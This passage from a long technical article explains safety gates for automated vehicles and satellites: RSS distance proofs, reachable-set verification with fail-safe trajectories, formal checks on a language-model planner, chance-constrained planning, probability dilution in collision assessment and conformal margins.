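In their model, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits as long as the gap is safe. Once it isn't, they must carry out the proper response. This cycle of deciding and moving can repeat any number of times. The proof depends on showing that, through every repetition, the rear car could stop no farther ahead than the front car could. The proof therefore covers every planner that stays within these limits, and all values of the response time, acceleration and braking that meet a few basic conditions.

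Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe distance is as short as it can be. If the cars start even slightly closer together, some permitted combination of accelerations leads to a collision. This is a stronger result than the rover engineers have for ACE, whose shortcuts make some of its ranges wider than necessary. However, the distance is the minimum only for the worst case. Drivers who leave less room usually avoid a collision, because the car in front rarely brakes as hard as it can.

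The proof covers only movement along the lane, with one version for cars driving in the same direction and another for oncoming cars. The sideways rules are harder to verify. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping in between, so the lengthwise proof doesn't apply directly. The model also leaves out tyre friction. With friction included, the cars' motion would no longer follow a simple formula.

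*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) goes beyond a single lane by simplifying sideways movement. It models a car that must cross several lanes and reach a set position while three other vehicles drive nearby. The model records the car's position across the road only as a lane number, and counts the car as being in both lanes while it changes from one to the other. The aim is to show that the car keeps the RSS distance to any vehicle ahead of it throughout the manoeuvre.

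A proof about a model applies to a real car only while the car behaves like the model. Strauss and Mitsch generated monitors that check this while the software runs. In one simulated test, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating when it should have begun the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that moment, when switching to the proper response would still have prevented the collision that followed.

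### RSS in use

Strauss and Mitsch report that Mobileye has deployed RSS as the basis for its self-driving car. Other developers use RSS as a reference. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that run some of their driving functions on computers elsewhere. Any extra delay would increase the safe distance given by the formula. In the 56.5 m example, raising the response time from 1 to 1.1 seconds adds 3.3 m, and raising it to 2 seconds brings the distance to 91 m.

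RSS also needs the authority to enforce its response. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several safety monitors on a learned planner in simulation. In one scene, RSS detects animals crossing the road and requests braking, but the software that chooses between proposals selects the planner's original trajectory because it has a higher score. The car brakes later, too late to avoid a collision. In another scene, with a pedestrian in the lane, the car with RSS finishes without a collision, while the unmonitored planner hits the pedestrian. Both scenes were picked to illustrate a competing system, so they are weak evidence of how often RSS succeeds. But the first shows a design error that any gate could have, which is letting a trajectory's score override the safety check. ACE avoids this by giving a dangerous path an infinite cost, which no other advantage can outweigh.

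### Every position another car could reach

In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, the Munich researchers Pek, Koschi and Althoff describe a traffic situation by 63 quantities, such as the speeds of ten nearby vehicles and the widths of five lanes. If each could take just 20 values, there would be about 10⁸² situations. Nobody can test them all in advance, so the car should check each plan on the road, in the situation it is actually in. This is called online verification.

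The check uses reachable sets, which contain all the positions that a vehicle or person could occupy at a given time under stated assumptions. The car starts with a small region around each road user's measured position, to allow for measurement errors. It then computes everywhere the road user could end up, using every acceleration and steering movement that a mathematical model of that type of road user allows.

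These sets grow quickly. Pek and colleagues use a maximum acceleration of 8 m/s² in their examples. At that limit, a car driving at 20 m/s could be 16 to 24 m further along its lane after one second, depending on whether it brakes or accelerates. After two seconds the range is 24 to 56 m. After three it is 25 to 96 m, since a car that brakes fully stops after 25 m. The range widens from 8 m to 71 m between the first second and the third, and a set for a busy street would soon cover the whole road.

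Traffic rules keep the sets smaller. The software assumes that drivers don't reverse in their lane, that they stop accelerating once they reach a specified speed, and that they only change to lanes running in the same direction. If a driver breaks a rule, the software drops that assumption for that driver and enlarges the set. It can do this only after the violation has begun, so a plan that the car verified a moment earlier did not allow for a driver crossing the centre line.

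The car's own position is uncertain too, because the car never follows a plan perfectly. The software also computes the set of positions the car could occupy given steering errors, sensor noise and other disturbances. If this set doesn't overlap with any other road user's set at any time during the plan, the plan is free of collisions as long as the assumptions hold.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own method has a similar weakness, since it assumes legal behaviour until somebody breaks a rule. It differs in practice because they state the permitted behaviour explicitly, so authorities can inspect and certify it. They also object that RSS lacks a formal specification. Strauss and Mitsch have since partly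 answered this objection by formalising the lengthwise rules.

### A way out attached to every plan

Even if other road users are assumed to obey traffic rules, their reachable sets are too large for a car to verify a long plan. Pek and Althoff therefore use two trajectories. The ordinary planner proposes a long, comfortable one based on what other drivers will most likely do. The verifier looks for an initial part of it that is safe whatever they legally do, and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state and is also safe against every legal movement of the others. The car may only carry out the verified initial part together with its fail-safe trajectory.

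The fail-safe trajectory branches off from the planned one at the last point from which the verifier can still find a safe path. This late start interferes with the planner as little as possible. The trajectory can leave the lane instead of stopping in it, as in one of Pek and colleagues' motorway examples, where the car moves onto the hard shoulder.

The manoeuvre must also end somewhere the car can remain safe. A trajectory that is collision-free for three seconds could still end with the car travelling fast a few metres behind a braking lorry. Pek and Althoff rule this out by requiring the fail-safe trajectory to end in an "invariably safe set", which contains only states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

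The car can then keep a verified safe plan for the whole journey. Suppose it starts with a verified plan to drive on for one second and then brake to a stop. During that second, the planner proposes to overtake. If the verifier finds a fail-safe trajectory that can follow the beginning of the overtaking manoeuvre, the two together replace the old plan. If it doesn't, the car keeps the old plan and brakes when the second is over. The old plan is still safe because it already allowed for everything other drivers could legally do in the meantime. The same reasoning applies in every later planning cycle. As with RSS, the proof is by induction and requires the car to begin in a safe state.

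This also protects the car against some failures of its own computer. Pek and colleagues propose storing the latest fail-safe trajectory in a separate, redundant memory, so that the car can still carry it out if the computer crashes. As in Simplex, engineers can change the planner without recertifying it, and only the safety layer needs a proof. In the prototypes, that layer is a few thousand lines of code.

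In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever legal movements other road users make. If a collision occurs, the stored sets can serve as evidence that another road user broke a traffic rule, provided the sensors located everyone correctly.

### Tests with a car and with recorded traffic

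Pek reports more than a hundred tests with a real BMW 7-series, including some in which the planner produced random steering and acceleration. The thesis also covers planners that used machine learning, which Pek assessed in numerical experiments, and planners that actively ignored other road users. In every scenario, on the test vehicle or in simulation, the car carried out only safe trajectories. A planner that ignores other road users will keep proposing dangerous plans, so testing with one directly checks whether the gate can make up for a bad planner. The vehicles and pedestrians that the BMW had to avoid were simulated, which was sensible when the planner might steer at random, but the tests therefore did not include the errors a car makes when it has to detect real people.

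The opposite concern is that the gate might refuse so many plans that nobody would want to use the car. Pek tested this with recordings of dense urban traffic, including left turns at a junction, lane changes and pedestrians stepping into the road, and concludes that the verification did not make the car overly conservative. In a separate simulator study, people who used an adaptive cruise control with the safety layer reported feeling significantly safer and more comfortable. Both results are encouraging, but people in a recording can't react to the car. In real traffic, a driver might take advantage of a car that always leaves room, or might brake because the car behaved unexpectedly.

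### Checking the decisions of a language model

Since then, the same research group has used its verifier to check a planner that nobody can analyse in detail. In Lin, Illing and Althoff's *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model receives a written description of the traffic and returns a ranked list of manoeuvres, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane". The verifier takes the manoeuvres in order and computes which positions the car could reach while carrying out each one and avoiding other road users. If there is no such position at some point in the planning period, the verifier rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next. If none passes, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

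In one example, a car is approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user has told it to drive faster. The model's first choice is to accelerate into the right lane. This fails the check because after 2.4 seconds the vehicle ahead would take up all the space the car could move into. The second choice, to change lanes at a constant speed, fails for the same reason. The third, to slow down and stay in the lane, passes.

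The researchers then compared their system with DiLu, which is also built around a language model but has no formal check. They ran each system 30 times in each of three kinds of traffic in a motorway simulator. They also tested their verifier with a weaker prediction that considers only the most likely movement of each vehicle, and with and without three German traffic rules on following distance, unnecessary braking and speed.

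| Check | Runs without a collision: four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, dense traffic | Five lanes, dense traffic | Time steps in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu, no formal check | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | none |
| Most likely movement | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 6.5–7.3% |
| Most likely movement and traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25.0–26.1% |
| All possible movements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
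| All possible movements and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

When the gate considered only other vehicles' most likely movements, it did little good in lighter traffic, where it had five collisions in 30 runs and DiLu had two. Lin and colleagues explain that the car may already have no safe action left when another vehicle does something unlikely. When the gate considered all possible movements, it had no collisions in any of the runs. The runs used only ten different starting situations for each kind of traffic, so they are weak statistical evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the proof.

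The proof relies heavily on the fail-safe trajectory. Computing the reachable sets exactly would take too long, so the software uses slightly larger ones. This is cautious for other vehicles but risky for the car's own options, because the larger set might contain positions that the car can't reach. A manoeuvre could in principle pass the test even though no drivable path exists. The car is still safe if it has a verified fail-safe trajectory ready, so the software computes one in parallel.

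The verifier is much faster than the models that suggest the manoeuvres. It took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.67 seconds for a much smaller model running on a local computer. The simulated car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so neither model could have kept up in real traffic. Lin and colleagues have not yet tested the system in a real vehicle.

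Some developers use a learned safety filter instead of a proof. In an experiment in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), a neural network was supposed to override the controller whenever an action looked unsafe, but only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. The paper's own method, which uses reachable sets, certified that every run would be safe. The paper covers only simple models of a wheeled robot and a drone, so it doesn't show that the method would work for a car in traffic. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes a related problem with filters that take their safety limits from past data. An unfamiliar situation may have no safe precedent in the data, and it is hard to prove that the vehicle will still have a safe action in the next planning cycle, as the induction behind fail-safe trajectories requires.

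A planner can also go wrong without causing a collision. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that methods such as RSS check distances and speeds, and aren't designed to detect when a language model has misinterpreted a direction. A car that turns left when it should have turned right can still pass every distance check.

The bound has drawbacks, and the simulations of Lin and colleagues give a rough idea of their size. In lighter traffic, the car that allowed for all possible movements covered 113.6 m, against 116.5 m for DiLu in its completed runs. On the crowded five-lane road it covered 86.4 m against 102.4 m. It also kept to the German rule against unnecessary hard braking in only about half of the time steps. Adding the traffic rules to the check improved this, but the car then spent about a quarter of its time in fail-safe mode and covered only 72.2 m on the five-lane road. Most of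 the simulated drives began with the car too close to the vehicle in front, so it had to brake hard at the start to create a legal gap.

The traffic rules can also leave the car with no legal manoeuvre. In the junction example, slowing down in the lane was safe from collisions but failed once the verifier applied the traffic rules. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance by braking gently, and braking hard would have broken the rule against abrupt braking. Its only option was the fail-safe trajectory, which brought it to a standstill.

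## The case for accepting a small probability of collision

ACE, RSS and the reachable-set methods guarantee safety only while errors stay within an assumed limit, but many errors have no such limit. A position estimate that is usually right to within 20 cm will sometimes be off by half a metre and, very rarely, by two metres. Engineers often model such errors with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which gives even enormous errors a tiny but nonzero probability. Under that model, a gate that required safety for every possible error would have to reject every plan.

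The alternative is a chance constraint, which sets a tolerable risk of collision and requires a plan's computed risk to stay below it. Supporters can argue that designers who use worst-case bounds also accept a risk but don't quantify it. For example, no test could show that ACE's 15 mm margin covers every error the cameras will ever make.

### Turning an error into a margin

Lars Blackmore, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams developed much of the theory of chance-constrained planning for vehicles. Its basic step is to replace an uncertain position with an exact one plus a safety margin.

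Suppose a rover drives past a long, straight ledge, and its sideways position has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. (The standard deviation, σ, measures the typical size of an error. About two thirds of Gaussian errors are smaller than σ.) The rover hits the ledge only if it is too far to that side. A Gaussian error exceeds 2.33σ in one given direction 1% of the time, so the risk at that moment is 1% if the planned path stays

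2.33 × 0.2 m = 0.47 m

from the ledge. The planner can then move the ledge 0.47 m towards the rover on its map and plan as if the position were exact. This makes the method cheap enough to run inside a planner that compares many paths.

The margin is this small only because the errors are assumed to follow a bell curve. *Moment State Dynamical Systems for Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Motion Planning* (2020) uses a more cautious rule, Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and the standard deviation. For a distribution of any shape, the chance of an error above kσ in one direction is at most 1/(1 + k²). To bring that down to 1%, k has to be 9.95, which means the rover must stay 1.99 m from the ledge. Assuming a bell curve therefore cuts the margin by about a metre and a half, but the cut depends on how likely rare, large errors are assumed to be, and those errors are the hardest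 to check against data.

### One risk budget for the whole plan

A 1% limit at each moment can add up to a much larger risk over a plan. The probability of a collision somewhere in the plan is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step (Boole's inequality), so planners usually keep that sum within the limit for the whole plan. If a 20-step plan may carry a 1% risk in total, each step can have 0.05%. A Gaussian error exceeds 3.29σ in one direction 0.05% of the time, so the margin at each step grows from 0.47 m to 0.66 m. Cutting the permitted risk per step by a factor of 20 increases the margin by only about 40% because the bell curve falls off so steeply.

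The same division works for a whole day. If a rover drives 400 m in one-metre steps and the day's budget is 1%, each step gets 0.0025% and the margin is 0.81 m. The margin is only slightly larger, but it depends more on the tail of the curve. An error of that size should occur about once in 40,000 samples, so a team would need a very large amount of test driving to check whether it is that rare.

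The planner doesn't have to divide the risk equally among the steps. Suppose one of the 20 steps leads past a rock with room for a margin of only 0.50 m. The plan fails under an equal division, since that step needs 0.66 m. But a 0.50 m margin carries a risk of 0.62%, which leaves 0.38% for the other 19 steps. They each get 0.02% and need a margin of 0.71 m. If the rest of the route is open enough for that, the plan passes with the same total risk. Engineers call this risk allocation, and it lets the planner accept more risk where space is tight.

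The way the software divides the risk can determine whether it finds a path. A vehicle avoids a four-sided obstacle if it stays beyond any one of the sides, but *Using Uncertainty Data in Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning* (2019) gives every side of every obstacle an equal share of the risk at every step. In the rover example, one four-sided obstacle and 20 steps result in 80 shares and a margin of 0.73 m. *A Real-Time Approach for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamic Obstacles* (2020) shows that the sides of an obstacle don't need separate shares. Without them, the margin returns to 0.66 m, and several obstacles together are less likely to leave the planner without a permitted path.

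Boole's inequality can still overstate the risk considerably. If the errors at the 20 steps were independent, the true total would be 0.995%, almost exactly the budget. But a rover whose position estimate is off by 30 cm at one step will probably be off by about 30 cm at the next. In the extreme case, where the error is the same at every step, an error large enough to cause a collision at one step would do so at all of them. The plan's true risk would then be 0.05%, a twentieth of the budget, and a margin of 0.47 m would have been enough. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) says that such planners are too conservative because they neglect these correlations.

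The other common method keeps an entire region of likely positions clear of obstacles. For a rover with equal errors in both directions, a circle with a radius of 3.03σ contains the true position 99% of the time, so the rover would need 0.61 m of room at a single step instead of 0.47 m. The margin is larger because the circle also covers errors that would carry the rover away from the ledge. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) reports that this method is generally the more conservative of the two.

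Some planners combine a chance constraint with a worst case. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) sets one limit on the probability of hitting any obstacle or leaving the permitted area during the plan, and requires the plan to meet it under the least favourable error distribution in a given set. The designer no longer has to rely on a single assumed distribution, but has to accept larger margins.

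### Counting collisions in simulation

A planner can avoid most of these approximations by simulating the plan many times, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. In each run, the computer draws random errors for the position, the steering and the obstacles, simulates the plan with them, and records whether the vehicle hits anything. The share of runs with a collision is the estimated collision probability. Errors can have any distribution that the computer can sample from, obstacles can have any shape, and an offset that lasts from one step to the next is included automatically.

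Estimating a small risk by simulation takes many runs. A 1% risk takes about 9,900 runs to estimate with a typical error of a tenth of its value, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about a million. Even if each run took only the 0.3 seconds that ACE needs for a path, evaluating one candidate path with 9,900 runs would take about 50 minutes. Engineers can reduce the number of runs by simulating dangerous errors more often than they really occur and giving each of those runs less weight, but they must know in advance which errors are dangerous.

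Monte Carlo estimation removes calculation error but doesn't correct wrong assumptions. If the real camera makes large errors more often than the simulated one, a million runs will give a precise but wrong estimate of the collision probability.

### The gate that satellites already use

Satellite operators apply a probability gate every day. When a satellite is due to pass close to another object in orbit (a conjunction), they compute the probability of a collision and move the satellite if that probability is too high. The plan being checked is to stay in the present orbit, and rejecting it means making an avoidance manoeuvre.

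Before spacecraft operators had good estimates of the errors in their predictions, they had only the predicted miss distance. A predicted miss of 200 m is much less reassuring if the prediction is accurate to 150 m than if it is accurate to 10 m. Hejduk and Snow (2024) write in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that operators therefore needed very large distance limits, which caused so many false alarms that they assessed close approaches only in special circumstances. By 1992, researchers working for the Space Shuttle programme had developed a way to calculate the probability of collision, and it has since become the standard.

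Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, describe the calculation. The software predicts both objects' positions at their closest approach and combines the two position errors into one. It also combines the two objects' sizes into a single radius, R. Most encounters are so brief that the objects move in practically straight lines, so only the plane at right angles to their relative motion matters. The objects collide if their true separation in that plane is less than R. With a predicted separation of d₁ and d₂ along the two axes, and errors of σ₁ and σ₂, the probability is

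P = ∬ 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) · exp(−(x − d₁)²/2σ₁² − (y − d₂)²/2σ₂²) dx dy,

where the integral covers the circle x² + y² ≤ R². A computer can evaluate it in less than a thousandth of a second, so this gate has none of the delay that Monte Carlo estimation would bring.

NASA's conjunction team acts when the probability of collision exceeds 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. SpaceX (2026) uses a much stricter limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for its Starlink internet satellites, along with criteria based on miss distance. From December 2025 to May 2026, its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres and its second-generation satellites made 142,015, for a total of 207,152, or about 1,100 a day. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports 148,696 manoeuvres for the previous half-year and a full-year total more than three times the 2024 figure.

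SpaceX had lowered its threshold, as de Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, and a stricter check rejects more plans even if nothing else changes. The increase therefore doesn't show that orbits became three times as dangerous. The count is also hard to convert into collisions prevented. If each of the 207,152 encounters had carried a collision probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷, ignoring them all would have caused 0.06 collisions on average. The real probabilities varied, and Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that even a correct sum may not match the long-run frequency of collisions, because the calculation depends on a questionable hidden assumption.

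### How worse tracking can make a plan pass

When the objects are small compared with the errors, and the errors are equal in both directions, the integral reduces to a simple formula:

P ≈ (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²).

The exponential is the chance that tracking errors alone would show a miss of at least d if the two objects were heading for the same point. The fraction R²/2σ² compares the size of the target with the size of the error. As tracking gets worse, the exponential rises towards 1, because a large error can easily make a collision course look like a miss. But the fraction keeps shrinking, so the product of the two, which is the collision probability, eventually falls.

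For two objects with a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss of 200 m, the results are:

| Position error σ | Computed probability P | Decision at a limit of 10⁻⁴ | Head-on collisions that would look like a miss of 200 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | stay in orbit | 0.03% |
| 141 m | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | manoeuvre | 37% |
| 1,000 m | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | stay in orbit | 98% |

When the tracking uncertainty σ is 50 m, the satellite can stay where it is because the data make a collision very unlikely. When σ is 1,000 m, the data provide little evidence against a collision, but the plan still passes. P is highest when σ equals d/√2, which is 141 m here, and any further increase in σ makes the encounter look safer, an effect specialists call probability dilution. An operator could therefore turn a refusal into a pass by discarding good measurements.

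The formula is just as sensitive to an error estimate that is too small. If an operator claims an error of 50 m and the true error is 141 m, the computed risk is more than a hundred times too low. SpaceX complains that some operators publish predictions with "unrealistic or overly optimistic covariances". A covariance describes how large the errors in a prediction could be.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, trace dilution to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose that two satellites are on course to collide, and one has a broken thruster that can only push it in a random direction. A harder push makes a miss more likely, so more randomness makes the satellite safer. Tracking errors, however, affect the operator's estimate without moving the satellite. The same formula covers both cases, but the thruster case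 is the only one in which a low result means that a collision is unlikely.

They also calculated how often the gate would miss a real collision. At the time, NASA treated a probability above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. If the tracking error was 10 times the combined radius, this limit would flag 91.2% of head-on collisions. At 20 times, it would flag 64.8%. Above about 34 times, it would flag none, because even a predicted direct hit would give a probability below the limit. For a combined radius of 5 m, the limit would flag no collisions once the error exceeded 170 m, and errors of hundreds of metres are normal.

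The short formula reproduces these figures and also gives figures for the current limits. P is largest, at R²/2σ², when the predicted miss distance is zero. The share of head-on collisions that a gate fails to catch is its limit divided by this maximum.

| Tracking error as a multiple of R | Largest P the gate can compute | Missed at 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Missed at 10⁻⁴ (NASA) | Missed at 3 × 10⁻⁷ (SpaceX) |
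|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 9% | 2% | 0.006% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 35% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | all | 50% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | all | all | 0.6% |

Balch and colleagues call it unproductive to keep lowering the limit, because no single limit gives the same detection rate for every quality of tracking. The values in the last column vary by a factor of 100 from top to bottom, which supports their point about variation. But the values also suggest that a very low limit meets most of an operator's needs, provided that the satellites can carry out the manoeuvres it requires. SpaceX's satellites each average 36 to 46 manoeuvres a year.

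Dilution matters much less for the rover beside the ledge. The rover's margin is a fixed multiple of σ, so if the position error doubles, the margin doubles. Dilution affects the satellite case because a satellite is a small target in a wide plane, and a large enough error spreads almost all the probability elsewhere. The planner represents the ledge as filling everything on one side of a line, so no amount of error can spread the probability past it.

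A road vehicle can still run into the problem if its gate integrates over a small obstacle. Suppose a car and a pedestrian would touch if they came within 1 m of each other, and the pedestrian's predicted position a few seconds ahead has an error of 10 m in each direction. The computed probability of collision at that moment can't exceed 0.5%, so a gate with a 1% limit would never refuse a plan because of it. The probability should be lower when the pedestrian really might walk in many directions, but it shouldn't be lower because a camera image is blurred.

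### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is one case of a general fault. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution over an unknown, fixed quantity, with a density that stays finite. For any level of belief below 100%, such as 99%, and any frequency below 100%, such as 99.9%, there is a false statement about the quantity to which the method will give at least that much belief at least that often.

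To prove this, suppose that a radar measures an object's position along a line with a Gaussian error of 100 m. The bell curve then peaks at about 0.004 per metre, so no 2 m stretch can contain more than 0.8% of the probability. The statement "the object is outside the 2 m stretch centred on its true position" is false, but the method will always give it at least 99.2% belief. A shorter stretch raises this minimum.

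The theorem matters in orbit because one of the statements it affects is "these satellites will miss each other". If they are going to collide, the true separation lies inside a tiny circle, and the operator is asking whether it lies outside. The theorem may matter less elsewhere, since nobody would normally ask about a 2 m stretch around a point that they don't know. Balch and colleagues accept that engineers must check case by case whether anybody cares about the affected statements.

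They attribute the problem to the rule that probabilities must add up to 100%. An operator with poor data has little reason to believe there will be a collision, but any probability not assigned to "collision" automatically goes to "miss". The calculation cannot represent the possibility that the data support neither.

As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose to draw a region around each satellite's estimated position that contains the true position with a stated confidence, and to manoeuvre whenever the two regions come closer than the satellites' combined radius. The regions grow as the tracking gets worse, so the check refuses a plan when the positions are too uncertain. If the errors are Gaussian and unbiased, a region four standard deviations in radius contains its satellite 99.9% of the time, and the check misses a real collision at most 0.227% of the time. Overlapping regions mean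 only that the data haven't ruled out a collision, which may still be unlikely. Balch and colleagues expect a prudent operator with a few days left to take more measurements before deciding to move.

### Replies from statisticians and from NASA

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the usual calculation misleads but attribute this to a narrower cause. The calculation starts by treating all positions in the plane as equally likely. Far more of the plane is distant from the other satellite than close to it, so the calculation favours a miss before any data arrive. They instead work with the distance directly. Their measure of confidence in a collision is how often the tracking would show a separation at least as large as the observed one if the satellites were only just going to touch.

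They tested this on a simulated glancing collision, with a combined radius of 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99, drawing 100,000 sets of measurements at each noise level. As the noise increased, the usual method gave higher and higher confidence in a miss. Their method wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only about 5% of cases, as it should. In one example, with an observed distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, their method gave 22% confidence in a collision, while the usual method gave about 5%.

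In the 200 m example, this measure is practically the same as the last column of the first table. At an error of 1,000 m, it gives 98% confidence in a collision. This means only that the data are almost exactly what a collision course would produce, but it would alarm anybody who read it as a forecast. If a satellite could stay in its orbit only when this value was low, it would have to manoeuvre for nearly every badly tracked object that came near.

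Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, object that the new method can also produce false confidence. It is reliable for one-sided statements, such as "the distance is less than 2". But when the true distance is 2, it tends to give high confidence to the false statement that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They concede that satellite operators care only about a one-sided question, which leaves the two sides little to disagree about for conjunctions. Their warning applies to engineers who use a distribution built for one question to answer another.

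In NASA's reply, Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low probability from poor data isn't evidence of safety. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but their positions are still unknown. They classify such a result as "no conclusion" and argue that the satellite should then stay where it is, because a manoeuvre interrupts the mission and can go wrong, for instance if a thruster sticks.

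Hejduk and colleagues support this presumption with a comparison to debris that nobody can track. In 2019 the catalogue held about 22,000 objects, while models suggested there were 500,000 pieces of at least 1 cm, large enough to destroy most spacecraft. Operators launch satellites despite the 95% that are not in the catalogue. Hejduk and colleagues find it inconsistent to demand large manoeuvres for a few badly tracked objects while accepting the risk from hundreds of thousands of untracked ones. This argument is limited because an operator can track a known object again or move out of its way, but can do nothing about one that no radar detects. It is therefore more useful to compare the burden of those actions with the risk they remove.

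Their manoeuvre counts are more persuasive. They re-examined about 11,000 conjunctions of 12 NASA spacecraft and assessed the diluted ones as they stood one day before closest approach. The ordinary limit of 10⁻⁴ required 33 manoeuvres. A "maximum probability" rule, which shrinks the assumed error until P reaches its peak, required 75. A rule against overlapping regions, similar to the one Balch and colleagues propose, required 335. With a new radar about to multiply the number of known objects, the NASA team considered even the increase to 75 unsustainable and recommended treating diluted probabilities like any others.

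Five years later Hejduk and Snow were less worried about the maximum probability rule. They used NASA data from October 2018 to December 2023 and counted events per spacecraft per year, half a day before closest approach:

| Orbit height | Above the ordinary limit | Added by the maximum probability rule | Overlap of three-standard-deviation region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 0.95 | 1.13 | 75 |
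| 350–500 km | 8.06 | 3.88 | 248 |

They think operators could probably handle one more event a year in the higher orbits, or about four in the lower ones, but not an avoidance manoeuvre every day or two. So there is a practical correction for dilution, although it works case by case and doesn't cap the rate of missed collisions the way the overlap rule does.

Hejduk and Snow also describe a way to choose between the rules by their effect over a satellite's whole life. If a satellite would have a 4 × 10⁻⁴ chance of being hit by a trackable object without any gate, and the gate detects 90% of real collisions, the remaining risk is 0.1 × 4 × 10⁻⁴ = 4 × 10⁻⁵. An operator can compare the reduction in risk under each rule with the number of manoeuvres the rule requires. This lets the operator weigh missed collisions against false alarms, which a threshold for a single encounter doesn't do.

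### Margins taken from past errors

Conformal prediction is another way to set a safety margin. It calculates the margin from the recorded errors of earlier predictions and doesn't require those errors to follow a bell curve.

Suppose a delivery robot predicts where each pedestrian will walk during its next 20 steps. Its developers record 99 encounters and, for each one, note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any step. They take the 95th smallest of these 99 errors. If it is 0.8 m, the robot keeps 0.8 m, plus the sizes of the two bodies, away from every point on the predicted track. The next pedestrian then has at least a 95% probability of staying within the margin for the whole plan.

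The guarantee assumes that the new encounter is of the same kind as the old ones. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and 95 of those places are within the margin. In general, with n recorded cases and a permitted risk of δ, the margin is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ) in the sorted list, with the position rounded up to a whole number. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the predictor, which can be a neural network. If it predicts badly, the recorded errors are large and so is the margin, so poor predictions lead to more refusals, rather than fewer as with dilution. Because the developers recorded the worst error over a whole plan, they don't need to divide the risk among the steps.

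Setting a low limit on risk requires a lot of data. A 1% limit needs at least 99 recorded encounters, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ needs at least 9,999. With only the minimum number of encounters, the margin is the largest error on record, so one unusual encounter can determine it.

The guarantee is also an average over all encounters. If nine in ten encounters take place on quiet pavements, where the margin holds 99% of the time, and the rest at busy crossings, where it holds 59% of the time, it still holds 95% of the time overall. Developers can compute a separate margin for crossings, but only if they have recorded enough encounters there.

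The guarantee holds only if the new case is of the same kind as the old ones. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the cases would be just as probable in any other order. Successive frames from one drive don't satisfy this condition if each is treated as a separate case, because neighbouring frames share the same errors. This is one reason ACE's margin, which came from many samples along the same test drives, carries no such guarantee. Encounters recorded in summer may also not represent those in winter, when people walk differently and cameras see less.

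The robot's own driving can also break the condition. Pedestrians react to how closely the robot passes them, so a new margin changes the behaviour that the developers measured. They can record new encounters with the new margin, but the margin they compute from those will change the robot's driving again, and with it the pedestrians' behaviour.

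## The case for trusting a learned planner on its record

Worst-case bounds and collision probabilities both require engineers to write down what makes a trajectory dangerous. Many developers of self-driving cars doubt that anyone can do this fully for city traffic. They train a neural network on examples of driving, test it in simulation, release it in stages, and judge its safety mainly by how often it crashes. In this approach, a gate in the car is one of several layers of protection.

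### Why developers prefer learning to rules

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes the problems that rules create for developers. A conventional planner scores possible trajectories with a formula written by engineers and picks the best one. Whenever the formula handles a situation badly, somebody has to add a term or adjust the weights, and a new city brings new situations. Developers can improve a learned planner just by adding more recordings of good driving.

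*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), by the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a case in which a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes around it are clear. A check on distances alone would let the car drive past. Waymo's system includes a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text, which can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

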